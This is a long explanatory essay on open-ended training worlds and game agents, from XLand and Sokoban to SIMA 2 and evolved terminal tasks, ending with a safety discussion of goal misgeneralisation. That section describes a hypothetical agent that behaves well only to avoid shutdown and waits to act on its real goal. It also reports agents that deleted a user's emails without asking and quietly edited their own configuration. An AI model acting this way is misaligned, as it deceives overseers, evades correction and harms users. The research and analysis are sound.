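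The contrast also reflects which games and networks researchers have studied. They chose Sokoban because they expected it to require planning, and the DRC network is unusually easy to interpret because it is small, takes the whole board as input, and has a memory in which each part corresponds to a square. Its design may also make planning easier to learn, because each round of computation can extend a route from one square to the next. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a different type of network and preliminary results from a simplified version of Pac-Man, and they cite other researchers who found look-ahead in a chess-playing network. But these are all narrow games, and in 2025 Bush and colleagues called it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

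XLand agents would be harder to examine in this way because their three-dimensional world isn't divided into squares, which makes it less clear what the read-outs should predict. DeepMind's 2021 analysis of these agents did not look for plans. XLand-MiniGrid would be an easier place to start because it uses a flat grid. Researchers could ask the same questions about each square as they did in Sokoban, and also ask which objects the agent expects to combine.

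## Language models and machine-generated worlds, 2022 to 2026

Language models became far more general than the agents in XLand and Sokoban. Unlike those agents, they first learn to predict huge amounts of human writing, a stage called pretraining, and then train on tasks. This did not require a replay of evolution, because people had already written down much of what they know. Ngo had asked whether an environment alone can lead random weights to general intelligence, and that question remained open.

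Agents built on language models can now plan and carry out long tasks. Some of the evidence comes from terminal agents, which work on a computer by typing commands and using the output to decide what to do next. Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents*, found that the strongest models often solve machine-written tasks every time they try. The team wanted tasks that took Claude Opus 5 at least 30 turns on average and that it solved in at most four of eight attempts. Only 127 of 47,678 existing tasks qualified, though the team also rejected faulty tasks.

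The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* describes a more literal case of planning, in which a Gemini 4 model broke robot tasks into steps and a second model simulated the steps so that developers could rehearse them before a robot tried them. Some AI systems can therefore plan, but systems pretrained on human writing cannot be used to test whether a training world alone could produce planning.

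### What makes a system open-ended

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) that pretraining would not be enough for superhuman intelligence. They defined open-endedness in terms of an observer who tries to predict the series of artifacts a system produces, such as designs, game strategies or trained agents. The system is open-ended for that observer if its artifacts are both novel and learnable.

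Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts, and let E stand for the average over chance. The two conditions are:

- Novelty: for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Suppose an engineer watches a program design aircraft. After seeing ten designs, the engineer predicts the twentieth with an error of 3 and the thirtieth with an error of 5, so later designs are harder to predict. After seeing twenty, the engineer predicts the thirtieth with an error of 2, so the extra designs taught the engineer something. The program is therefore open-ended for the engineer. It is not open-ended for a mouse, which would learn nothing from the designs, or for an alien who knew far more about flight and would find none of them surprising.

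The definition excludes some things that are merely unpredictable. A television showing random noise stops being novel once the observer has learned how the noise is distributed. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated kinds of noise, every change is a surprise, but the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as open-ended, though narrow, because it kept finding strategies that were new to human experts and that the experts could learn from. They judge that AdA was open-ended for about a month, after which novelty began to level off because the task space and the network were too limited. Like POET's makers, they expect POET to run out of new challenges eventually.

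A language model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended to an observer who can model that dataset, because the observer eventually has nothing left to learn. No human can model a dataset the size of the internet, so Hughes and colleagues accept that such a model may look open-ended to people. They also accept that the argument weakens when developers retrain a model on new data or give it new material to work with.

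Hughes and colleagues base their case for open-endedness on the idea that a superhuman intelligence would have to make discoveries that people had not made. A model could in principle learn to do this from a fixed dataset, but the dataset would have to show how people reached their discoveries, and people seldom record that process fully. Hughes and colleagues think it would be faster for a system to work as scientists do, by proposing ideas, testing them and building on the results. A language model would help the system recognise which of the countless possible experiments people would find interesting.

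This is a good argument for letting AI systems gather their own evidence, but it does not show that open-endedness is essential. A system could do every existing job better than any person and then stop producing anything new. The definition also fits superhuman systems awkwardly, because a system would stop being open-ended for people once they could no longer follow its work, however inventive that work was.

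### An agent that practises in generated worlds

Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, turns a text description into a world that a user can explore with a keyboard and mouse. DeepMind calls it a world model, although it is separate from the agent that acts in the generated world.

In *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's SIMA Team used Genie 3 to train a game-playing agent. SIMA 2 sees the screen and controls the keyboard and mouse. The team trained a small Gemini model mostly on recordings of people playing games, along with some examples in which a larger Gemini model had supplied reasoning and dialogue. They then used reinforcement learning. SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, in the games it had trained on. In Minecraft, which neither agent had trained on, it completed 26 of 50 kinds of task, compared with two for SIMA 1.

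The team then let SIMA 2 improve without further human demonstrations:

1. A Gemini model proposes a task that the agent can probably achieve from where it is.
2. SIMA 2 attempts the task.
3. Another Gemini model rates a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, and 50 or more counts as a success.
4. The team trains SIMA 2 on the rated attempts, and the process repeats.

The team first tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that was new to the agent, with a fixed set of tasks in place of the first step. SIMA 2 succeeded at less than a quarter of the tasks at first, and eventually at all of them. Its average rating also passed that of people who had played for at least several hours. But Gemini supplied both the training scores and the final ratings, so SIMA 2 may partly have learned what Gemini rates highly. The team had adjusted the rating instructions to match human preferences, which reduces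 this problem but doesn't remove it.

A second test in ASKA is more convincing. The team ran the full loop, with Gemini choosing tasks to train the agent's weaker skills, such as using an unfamiliar crafting menu. People then directed the agent through the game. It built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than the original SIMA 2 did.

In Genie 3, the agent practised in city scenes and was tested in natural ones. Its ratings rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks. Practice in some generated worlds therefore helped in others that looked quite different. However, most of the tasks only required the agent to find its way to something.

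Clune, whose "Darwin Complete" format could express any learning environment, is a member of the SIMA Team, which describes its experiment as the first preliminary example of an agent learning inside a universal world model. The word "universal" overstates what the model can do, because Google DeepMind (2025) listed a limit of a few minutes of continuous interaction for Genie 3. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans* reports that its October 2026 successor keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as before. An agent cannot practise tasks that take hours in such short-lived worlds. SIMA 2 also has a short memory and still struggles with very long tasks.

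### Worlds made of code and text

Games written as ordinary programs avoid drifting scenes. In Truong, Ying and colleagues' *PlayTrain* (2026), a Gemini model turns a short description into a complete game in a single file. A script checks that the game runs and that the same actions always produce the same pictures. Agents trained in 24 such games at an average of about a million steps per second on one machine with four graphics processors. One more prompt is usually enough to change the rules, as in a variant of the Atari game Breakout where the player has three balls at once and cannot get a lost one back.

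Language models can also simulate the computer an agent works on. The Qwen Team describes one such simulator in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026). When an agent types a command, the simulator predicts what a real terminal would print. It learned from more than 10 million recorded interactions and covers seven kinds of environment, including web search and Android phones. Developers can also tell it to make tasks harder, for instance by returning only part of a search result so the agent has to search further. The team reports that agents performed better after training in both simulated and real environments than after training in real ones alone.

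The Qwen Team also trained agents themselves to predict how an environment would respond, which improved the agents' results on seven benchmarks. Hubinger and colleagues had asked whether varied tasks would push a network towards search without anyone intending it, but the Qwen Team deliberately taught its agents prediction, one of the main parts of planning.

### Tasks that evolve

One way to keep tasks hard enough for an improving agent is to build new ones around its failures. Fan and colleagues point out that this gets harder as the agent fails less often. It also ties the new tasks to one agent's weaknesses and to the situations in the original tasks. They instead make tasks harder without reference to the agent, using a general measure of difficulty.

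They describe a solution as a series of steps. Each step has a scenario, which is a situation the agent faces, and a skill that the situation requires. The difficulty of the task is the sum over all steps of

−log p(scenario) − log p(skill in that scenario)

where p measures how common something is in tasks of that kind, judged from broad knowledge of the world.

In an invented example, a task has three steps. Each has a scenario with probability 1/4 and a skill with probability 1/2. With logarithms to base 2, each step contributes 2 + 1 = 3 bits, so the total is 9. There are three ways to raise it to 12:

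- add a fourth step of the same kind
- replace one skill with a rarer one of probability 1/16, which contributes 4 bits instead of 1
- replace one scenario with a rarer one of probability 1/32, which contributes 5 bits instead of 2

Rare things are not always hard, so the formula is only a rough guide. Its main use is to suggest these three kinds of change, which a group of AI agents then makes:

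1. One agent writes out the expected solution and changes it in one of the three ways. A reviewer sends back poor plans.
2. Another agent changes the task's instructions, files and tests to match the plan.
3. Automatic checks confirm that a reference solution passes the tests and that doing nothing fails them. A further check looks for other faults.
4. The new task becomes the starting point for the next generation.

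At the default setting, success rates for Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Tencent's Hy4 preview fell to zero within 15 generations, even though every task had a working solution. Adding steps lowered success rates the most. For Claude Opus 5, one generation of longer tasks lowered the rate by 7.1 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for new scenarios and 4.0 for new skills. Task length therefore still limits the strongest agents, though they can handle many long tasks.

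During training, the agent works through the generations in order. It attempts each task eight times and moves on once it succeeds at least seven times. In the first 50 training steps, this procedure gave the agent more tasks that it solved on some attempts and failed on others than random order did. Rutherford and colleagues had favoured the same kind of task with their p(1 − p) rule.

The team compared three ways of making tasks. For each, they had Claude Opus 5 write the same number of tasks and trained two smaller models on them for 200 steps. The table gives each model's best score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a separate set of command-line tasks with a four-hour limit per task.

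| How the team made new tasks | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Evolving existing tasks | 71.5% | 64.9% |
| Building tasks around the agent's failures | 62.9% | 55.1% |
| Merging difficult tasks | 60.0% | 52.8% |

Evolved tasks improved the two models by 14.4 and 18.0 points. The team tested the models every ten steps and reported the highest result, which slightly inflates the scores, but it did this for all three methods. A bigger uncertainty is that the evolved tasks also came with their own schedule, so some of the advantage may come from the order of the tasks and not from how the team made them.

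*SimWorld Studio* (2026) describes a system that adjusts to the agent more directly. A coding agent called SimCoder builds three-dimensional streets and cities, and a second agent has to find its way through them. The system has eight levels of difficulty, each with longer routes and more obstacles than the last. SimCoder moves to the next level when the second agent succeeds often enough.

The navigating agent is a pretrained language model whose weights never change. After each batch of attempts, it turns its failures into short written rules, such as turning round first if the goal is behind it, and adds them to a list. On a separate navigation benchmark, it succeeded in 90% of attempts after this training. An agent that practised only at level 3 reached 72%, and one with no practice reached 50%.

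The agent's success rate dropped when the level rose and then recovered, while the agent that practised only at level 3 stopped improving about halfway through. Practising at one level is a fairly weak comparison, though, and a simple schedule of steadily harder levels might have worked as well. The result still fits the XLand experiments, where removing the task filter hurt performance more than removing selection among agents.

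### Separating the world from the human data

The agent in SimWorld Studio succeeded in half of its navigation attempts before it had practised. A pretrained model has been trained on repair manuals, travel plans and commentaries on chess games, in which people compare courses of action and explain their choices. If it later plans in a generated world, that world may have taught it to plan or may only have prompted it to use what it had learned from those texts. In addition to pretraining, SIMA 2 learned from human players and from reasoning written by another Gemini model.

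Researchers could separate these influences by training the same type of network under four conditions.

| Starting point | No practice in the world | Practice in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | A baseline | The effect of the world and the network's design |
| Pretrained on human data | The effect of human data | The effect of both |

They would give all four agents the same probe tasks and look for plans inside the agents, as researchers did with the Sokoban network. If practice produced plans in an agent that started from random weights, the agent could not have copied them from human data. Repeating the experiment in a narrow world and a varied one would test whether variety matters. If no plans appeared, the result would be harder to interpret, because an agent that starts from random weights may never find a first reward to learn from.

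The *SIMA 2* team gave ordinary Gemini models the tasks from its ten training environments without training them on gameplay. The small model succeeded at 3.2% of the tasks and a larger one at 7.0%, despite considerable work on the instructions. The team concluded that pretraining on text and images alone does not produce skilled action in such worlds.

The models had to express every action as keyboard and mouse commands in an unfamiliar format, so their low scores are weak evidence that they could not plan. A model may correctly plan to gather wood for a campfire and still be unable to walk to a tree. Much of SIMA 2's training consisted of imitating people, so its improvement over these models does not measure the effect of the world alone. SIMA 1 learned language from scratch, but it too used human recordings, along with pretrained vision. A fair test would use simple controls and include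 an agent trained without any human data.

Even when an agent starts from random weights, human knowledge can influence its training through the choice of tasks. In *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs*, Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026) trained agents to fight battles in the strategy game StarCraft, using a pretrained model to choose each next battle from videos of the agents' play. In one case the agents had never won, but a video showed them gaining a clear advantage before they lost. The model kept them on the same battle, and they went on to win about 80% of the time. A rule based only on success rates would have given that battle no priority, because the agents' success rate was zero.

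If agents like these learned to plan, that would be good evidence that training can produce a planner. It would be weaker evidence that a process as blind as evolution can, because the model that chose the agents' training tasks had itself learned from people.

### What remains of the evolutionary conditions

The newer systems drop some of evolution's conditions and strengthen others.

| Evolutionary condition | SIMA 2 | Environment evolution | SimWorld Studio |
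|---|---|---|---|
| Varied and changing problems | Many games and generated scenes | Many computer tasks that grow harder | Many city scenes, but only navigation |
| Adapting rivals | None | None | None, since SimCoder adjusts the difficulty but does not compete |
| Selection by results | Partly, after imitating people | Partly, after pretraining on human data | Partly, since failures lead to new rules for a pretrained model |
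| Learning within a lifetime | Limited by a short memory | Possible within a long task | Yes, through written rules |
| Inheritance of learned behaviour | Human knowledge and trained weights | Human knowledge and trained weights | Human knowledge and a growing list of rules |
| Great length | Repeated rounds of practice in short-lived scenes | 15 generations of tasks and 200 training steps | Eight levels of difficulty |

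The biggest change is that a language model starts with a large part of recorded human culture, whereas XLand's agents could inherit only what earlier agents had learned in XLand. In this respect a language model is more like a person born today than like the first humans. People today also learn many of their planning methods from others, but their distant ancestors had to develop the ability to plan before anyone could teach it, and a pretrained agent skips that step.

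## What goals such training produces, and what that means for safety

A planner is only as safe as its goal, and training does not set that goal directly. Training rewards behaviour, and several goals can lead to the same behaviour until circumstances change. The agent that climbs to an empty ledge was an invented example, but researchers have produced real ones since 2021. The agents in these examples need not be planners, since a heuristic policy can also pursue the wrong thing skilfully.

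### How a correct reward can teach the wrong goal

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on generated levels where the coin was always at the far right. The agents' only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged enemies competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

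Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal other than the one its reward specified. The CoinRun agents' reward was correct throughout training, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same score. These agents lose reward by running past the coin, whereas the box-surfing seekers in hide-and-seek found an unintended way to earn theirs.

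The agents' test scores understate the failure, because the coin is often in their path. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59% of test levels, only slightly more than a baseline agent's 56%. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with an invisible coin. The agent's score hardly changed, so it had mostly been hitting the coin by accident.

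Langosco and colleagues give two conditions for this kind of failure. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, since an agent that has only memorised a sequence of moves will get stuck in a new environment. There must also be a proxy, a different goal that correlates with the intended one in training but not later. An agent is more likely to learn a proxy if it is simpler than the intended goal or is rewarded more often. Hunger is one such proxy for reproduction. A learner with limited experience can even do better at the intended goal by pursuing a good proxy.

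Sometimes it isn't clear which goal was the proxy. The same team trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had given no evidence of whether the colour or the shape mattered.

### The agent that followed a bad guide

The case closest to open-ended training comes from another DeepMind project, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Cultural General Intelligence Team, 2022), which aimed to produce an agent that could learn from others during a game, as people do. Its training environment, GoalCycle3D, is separate from XLand but uses XLand's division of each task into a world, a game and co-players, and also generates its tasks by algorithm.

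Each game has several coloured spheres on bumpy ground among obstacles. The agent has to visit them in a repeating order that it isn't told. It gets a point for each correct sphere and loses one for each wrong one. With five spheres, a random guess at the order is right one time in 12. In training, a guide that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it. The guide sometimes vanished, so the agent also learned to remember the route. Reward depended only on which spheres the agent visited, not on whether it followed the guide, although an extra training signal pushed the network to keep track of where the guide was.

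The agent learned to imitate the guide very well. Each order could be followed in two equally good directions, and in all 1,000 trials the agent completed the circuit in the direction the guide had shown.

Shah and colleagues then paired the agent with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following and kept losing points, although it could observe its own rewards. It scored far below an agent that moved at random, which usually scores 0 or 1. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and did little harm. The misled agent did worse because it could still cross difficult ground and find every wrong sphere. The team that built the agent also saw it repeat an incorrect route even after the guide had gone.

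The team was not surprised, because the agent had only ever met near-perfect guides. The automatic curriculum also played a part. In a simple world with four spheres and no obstacles, agents first learned to follow the guide, then to remember its route, and finally to work out the order of the spheres by trial and error, which earned more reward than following. The full curriculum prevented that last step, which suited a project about social learning. It made tasks harder when the agent relied heavily on its guide and easier when the agent relied on it too little.

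This example is valuable because nobody designed it to show a failure. Shah and colleagues say that many of their other cases were built to show goal misgeneralisation, so they are weak evidence of how common it is. The agent's developers suggest, but had not tested, training with a wider range of guides, including clumsy ones and ones with different goals, so that the agent learns whom to copy.

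### Finding the levels that reveal a wrong goal

A designer who knows which proxy an agent will learn can easily fix the problem. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. But designers usually don't know the proxy in advance. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) asked whether a generator could find the levels that reveal it without a designer's help. Their method uses regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the agent's own.

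Suppose a mouse gets 1 point for reaching the cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top-left corner in 99% of training mazes. A mouse that always runs to that corner may score nothing in the other 1%, but it still averages at least 0.99. If training stops once the average is within 0.02 of the best possible, it can stop with this mouse. The mouse could then score zero in mazes where the cheese is never in that corner.

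Call a level distinguishing if pursuing the proxy there can cost the agent some of its real reward. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and ε the shortfall at which training stops. With scores between 0 and 1, the paper proves that if

α ≤ ε

then some policy pursues the proxy everywhere and still counts as successfully trained. This shows only that the failure is possible. Whether gradient descent finds that policy depends on which solutions it favours, and the theorem leaves that out.

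A generator that maximises regret would pick only mazes with the cheese away from the corner, raising the corner-running mouse's average regret from 0.01 to 1. The second theorem covers policies whose worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible. If the agent can see the whole level, such a policy scores within ε of the best possible on any mix of levels the generator can produce, which the corner-running mouse can't do.

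The researchers tested this in three small grid worlds, with α set to zero, one, and values between one in 100,000 and one in ten. Ordinary training drew levels at random from the fixed mix. The last column shows roughly what share of distinguishing levels ordinary training needed for agents to learn the intended goal.

| World | Intended goal | Proxy | Share needed by ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
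| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

Two regret-based methods usually learned the intended goal with fewer distinguishing levels. One stores and replays high-regret levels, and the other also makes altered copies of them. In the corner world, both succeeded when 1% of levels were distinguishing. When the researchers supplied the exact regret, the copying method succeeded in all three worlds at every share of distinguishing levels above zero. It could multiply a few useful levels until the agent met them often.

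Exact regret is rarely available, though, so the practical version estimates the best achievable score on a level from the highest score the agent has ever reached there. In the keys-and-chests world, agents seldom reached a high score on the distinguishing levels, so the estimate was poor and the copying method did worse than ordinary training.

The methods can also replay only levels that have already come up, so both failed when the mix had no distinguishing levels, unless the generator could create new ones, for example by moving the cheese. Some agents that did well overall still missed the cheese in particular positions. The guarantee also weakens when the agent can't see everything, because some regret is then unavoidable, as in the T-shaped maze.

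The method assumes that designers can build the revealing situations and that the reward is correct in them. Both assumptions matter more outside a grid world. A generator can move cheese around a maze, but it can't easily stage a situation in which an AI system controls a power grid and nobody is watching. Abdel Sadek and colleagues hope the method will improve as AI does, because a more capable generator should be better at finding an agent's mistakes. That is plausible, but the estimates of regret would have to improve too.

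### What variety does to skills and goals

Hubinger and colleagues suggested keeping tasks narrow, because variety makes mesa-optimisers more likely. The experiments on goals seem to support the opposite approach, making tasks more varied so that wrong goals show up in training.

The evidence that variety produces planners is weak so far, because the clearest example is the Sokoban network, not an XLand agent. There is better evidence that variety produces robust skills, and those skills are enough to make a wrong goal harmful, as the misled follower shows. Planning could increase the harm. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of its world and a learned estimate of reward. If the estimate is biased, improving the world model can do harm, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong outcome.

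There is good evidence that variety in training can correct an agent's goals, but only if it separates the intended goal from the proxy. CoinRun's training levels differed in many ways, but this variety didn't help because the coin was always at the end of the level. Shah and colleagues found that scattering the coin over the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to learn to find it anywhere. In a maze with cheese in one corner, by contrast, Langosco and colleagues had to scatter the cheese over a fairly large area before the agent stopped relying on its location.

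The length of training games can also affect which goals agents learn. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, agents collected apples for reward and shields for protection from monsters. Some trained only on 25-step games, in which monsters were nearly always around. When these agents played 200-step games, they kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone, at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step games did not. The 25-step agents had been rewarded for apples and never for shields, so they had the information they needed, but it made too little difference to their scores.

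The two kinds of advice are therefore compatible in principle, because a training world can vary both the obstacles, which builds skill, and whatever the agent might mistake for its goal, which corrects the goal. Varying only the obstacles is the worst option, since it can produce a skilled agent that pursues the wrong goal.

XLand's task filter could make it harder to correct an agent that has learned the wrong goal. Such an agent might do no better than a random player on the tasks that would correct it, and the filter would then discard those tasks. The p(1 − p) rule, where p is the agent's success rate, has a similar problem because it gives a score of zero to any level the agent always fails. A regret-maximising generator would put such levels first. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had tested the alternatives to regret for correcting wrong goals. The p(1 − p) rule might still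 work where pursuing the wrong goal sometimes leads to success, as when a mouse that has learned to head for the corner passes the cheese on its way.

Some features of training never vary because nobody thinks to vary them. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that learned to book restaurants while arranging a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. When she asks for a video call during the pandemic, it tries to persuade her to go out to dinner instead. In XLand, every game lasts two minutes and obeys the same physics.

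The hardest case is a hypothetical agent that behaves well because it expects to be shut down otherwise. Shah and colleagues point out that it would act in training exactly like an agent with the intended goal. More tasks would expose it only if, in one of them, it believed it could get away with acting on its real goal, so they suggest also examining the computation inside the network. Planning would matter most here because it could let the agent wait for such a chance, whereas the follower of the bad guide reveals its mistake at once.

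### Agents that are told their goal

Animals inherit drives such as hunger, not fitness as an explicit goal. The CoinRun agents were in a similar position, since they had one unchanging goal and had to infer it from rewards. (Pope would object that a modern person is more like a new training run than an old agent in a new place.)

XLand's agents receive their goal as an input that varies from game to game, so a fixed habit such as always moving right would earn little reward. This helps protect against agents learning simple proxies for the goal, and the agents coped with goals they had not seen in training.

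The protection is incomplete, because an agent still has to learn what the input means. If purple spheres had always been upstairs, an agent might have learned that "hold a purple sphere" means "go upstairs". XLand moves objects around enough to make that mistake unlikely. A more likely mistake is to treat something that helps with almost every goal as a goal in itself, as happened in the keys-and-chests experiment. Langosco and colleagues trained agents where keys were scarce and only opened chests earned reward. When keys became plentiful, the agents collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, though they could not use the extras.

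In XLand, nearly every goal rewards the agent for each moment the goal stays satisfied, so it nearly always helps to stop other players from disturbing things. An agent might learn to interfere with others habitually, whatever its stated goal. Changing the goal from game to game would not correct this, because interfering increases reward under almost every goal. DeepMind did not test for this habit. A simple test would be to give the agent a goal that other players can't affect and see whether it still gets in their way.

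### Creativity against control

Clune's 2019 plan discussed safety in general terms. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) discusses it more fully, separating what the designers want, what the search process rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. In ordinary machine learning, the reward usually directly expresses what the designers want. In open-ended search, the designer is more like an economic regulator than an engineer, and the reward is more like a guess about which conditions will lead to what the designers want. For example, a designer might copy evolution in the hope of getting intelligence.

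Ecoffet and colleagues see a possible benefit in the gap between what evolution selected for and what humans want, which safety researchers usually treat as a warning. They argue that most of what people value, including justice, love and intellectual life, exists because people do not devote themselves to reproduction. In their view, it may even be desirable for agents to go beyond what the search rewarded.

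People approve of this departure, but they judge it by human standards, which the departure helped produce. Unlike natural selection, the developers of an AI system have views about how it should turn out. If the system departed from its training in the same way, it might approve of the result while the developers did not. Ecoffet and colleagues accept that a very capable system could in principle pursue something trivial. They say convergence on good values would be more likely if moral truths exist independently of anyone's opinion, but philosophers dispute whether such truths exist.

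Evidence on whether people can steer such processes is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes within about 30 generations, but an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia damaged wildlife without controlling the pests they were meant to eat. The fox breeders could check each generation for the trait they wanted, which nobody could do for toads in the wild. Training worlds are more like the fox farm because developers can check the agents there, at least until someone releases them.

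Ecoffet and colleagues make few firm recommendations, but they propose an experiment in which researchers run an open-ended system for a while, copy it, and continue each copy with different random events. If the copies ended up with similar agents, designers would have some hope of predicting what such a system produces.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) take a stronger position in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*. They adopt Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, which requires continual novelty. A system's later products are therefore harder to predict than its earlier ones, and a safety check on current products may not hold for later ones. They also argue that speed, novelty and safety form a trilemma, in which improving any two makes the third worse.

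The point about safety checks is sound, but unpredictable behavior is not necessarily harmful. For example, AlphaGo's moves surprised experts without endangering anyone. The trilemma is less convincing because the paper asserts it without deriving it. Its main illustration is OpenClaw, a system for running AI agents whose registry of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400 while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities. This shows that security can lag behind rapid growth, but it doesn't show that the lag is unavoidable.

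The paper's other examples are also precursors of open-ended systems. One OpenClaw agent began deleting a user's emails after the software compressed its memory and dropped an instruction to ask first. Another added instructions to its own configuration file every night, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

In training worlds, the value of safety testing depends a lot on when the open-ended part stops. DeepMind tested XLand's agents after their weights were fixed, so testers could examine an unchanging network, although it might still behave unexpectedly in new situations. If a system keeps changing its weights, instructions or tools after release, its safety tests go out of date. Sheth and colleagues recommend continual testing for such systems, limits on how far each new product may differ from the last, and overseers that adapt with the system.

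Some researchers think open-ended methods benefit safety because they can generate difficult tests for other systems. Sheth and colleagues agree, but say that the same methods can produce failures outside the range that anyone has tested. The work on regret supports both points, since its generators exposed wrong goals in most cases but missed them in others. Others argue that constraints would be ineffective or would slow down valuable research. Sheth and colleagues reply that analyzing the risks early need not restrict research broadly, and could prevent a harsher reaction after an accident.

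### Raising cooperative agents

Another objection is that cooperation might develop without anyone imposing it. Humans evolved in groups, and many care about others. If social life produced that concern in humans, the right training world might produce it in AI systems.

Jacob Cannell, who argues that evolution succeeded at alignment, proposed a version of this in the 2022 essay *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*. Developers would raise agents in closed simulations, watch how they treat one another, and keep the designs that produce altruists. The agents would not know that they were in a simulation, so they would have no reason to fake good behavior to avoid being shut down. Keeping them unaware would also rule out ordinary pretraining on human text, which is full of information about computers and AI. Developers would therefore lose the main source of today's general abilities.

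Softmax, a company co-founded by Emmett Shear, trains many agents together in simulated worlds. It hopes that agents that depend on one another will come to act for the good of the group, somewhat as cells do in a body.

The hide-and-seek and XLand experiments give these hopes only limited support. Hiders worked together, but they shared a reward, so helping a teammate was the same as helping themselves. XLand's later agents appeared to cooperate more, though simpler explanations were possible. Sheth and colleagues note that coordination in a controlled setting is not evidence that a system will regulate itself elsewhere. The tame foxes are more encouraging because they show that selection can change how animals treat people within a few decades, though breeders selected them specifically for tameness.

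Goal misgeneralisation can also affect cooperation. In a world where cooperation is always rewarded, an agent that cares about its partners and an agent that cares only about the reward will behave alike. The cultural-transmission agent shows another risk, since training with honest guides left it unable to recognise a bad one. Researchers could check for both problems by pairing a cooperative agent with a partner too weak to help or retaliate, and then with one that exploits it. An agent that cares about others should still help the weak partner when it gains nothing, and should learn to stop trusting the partner that exploits it.
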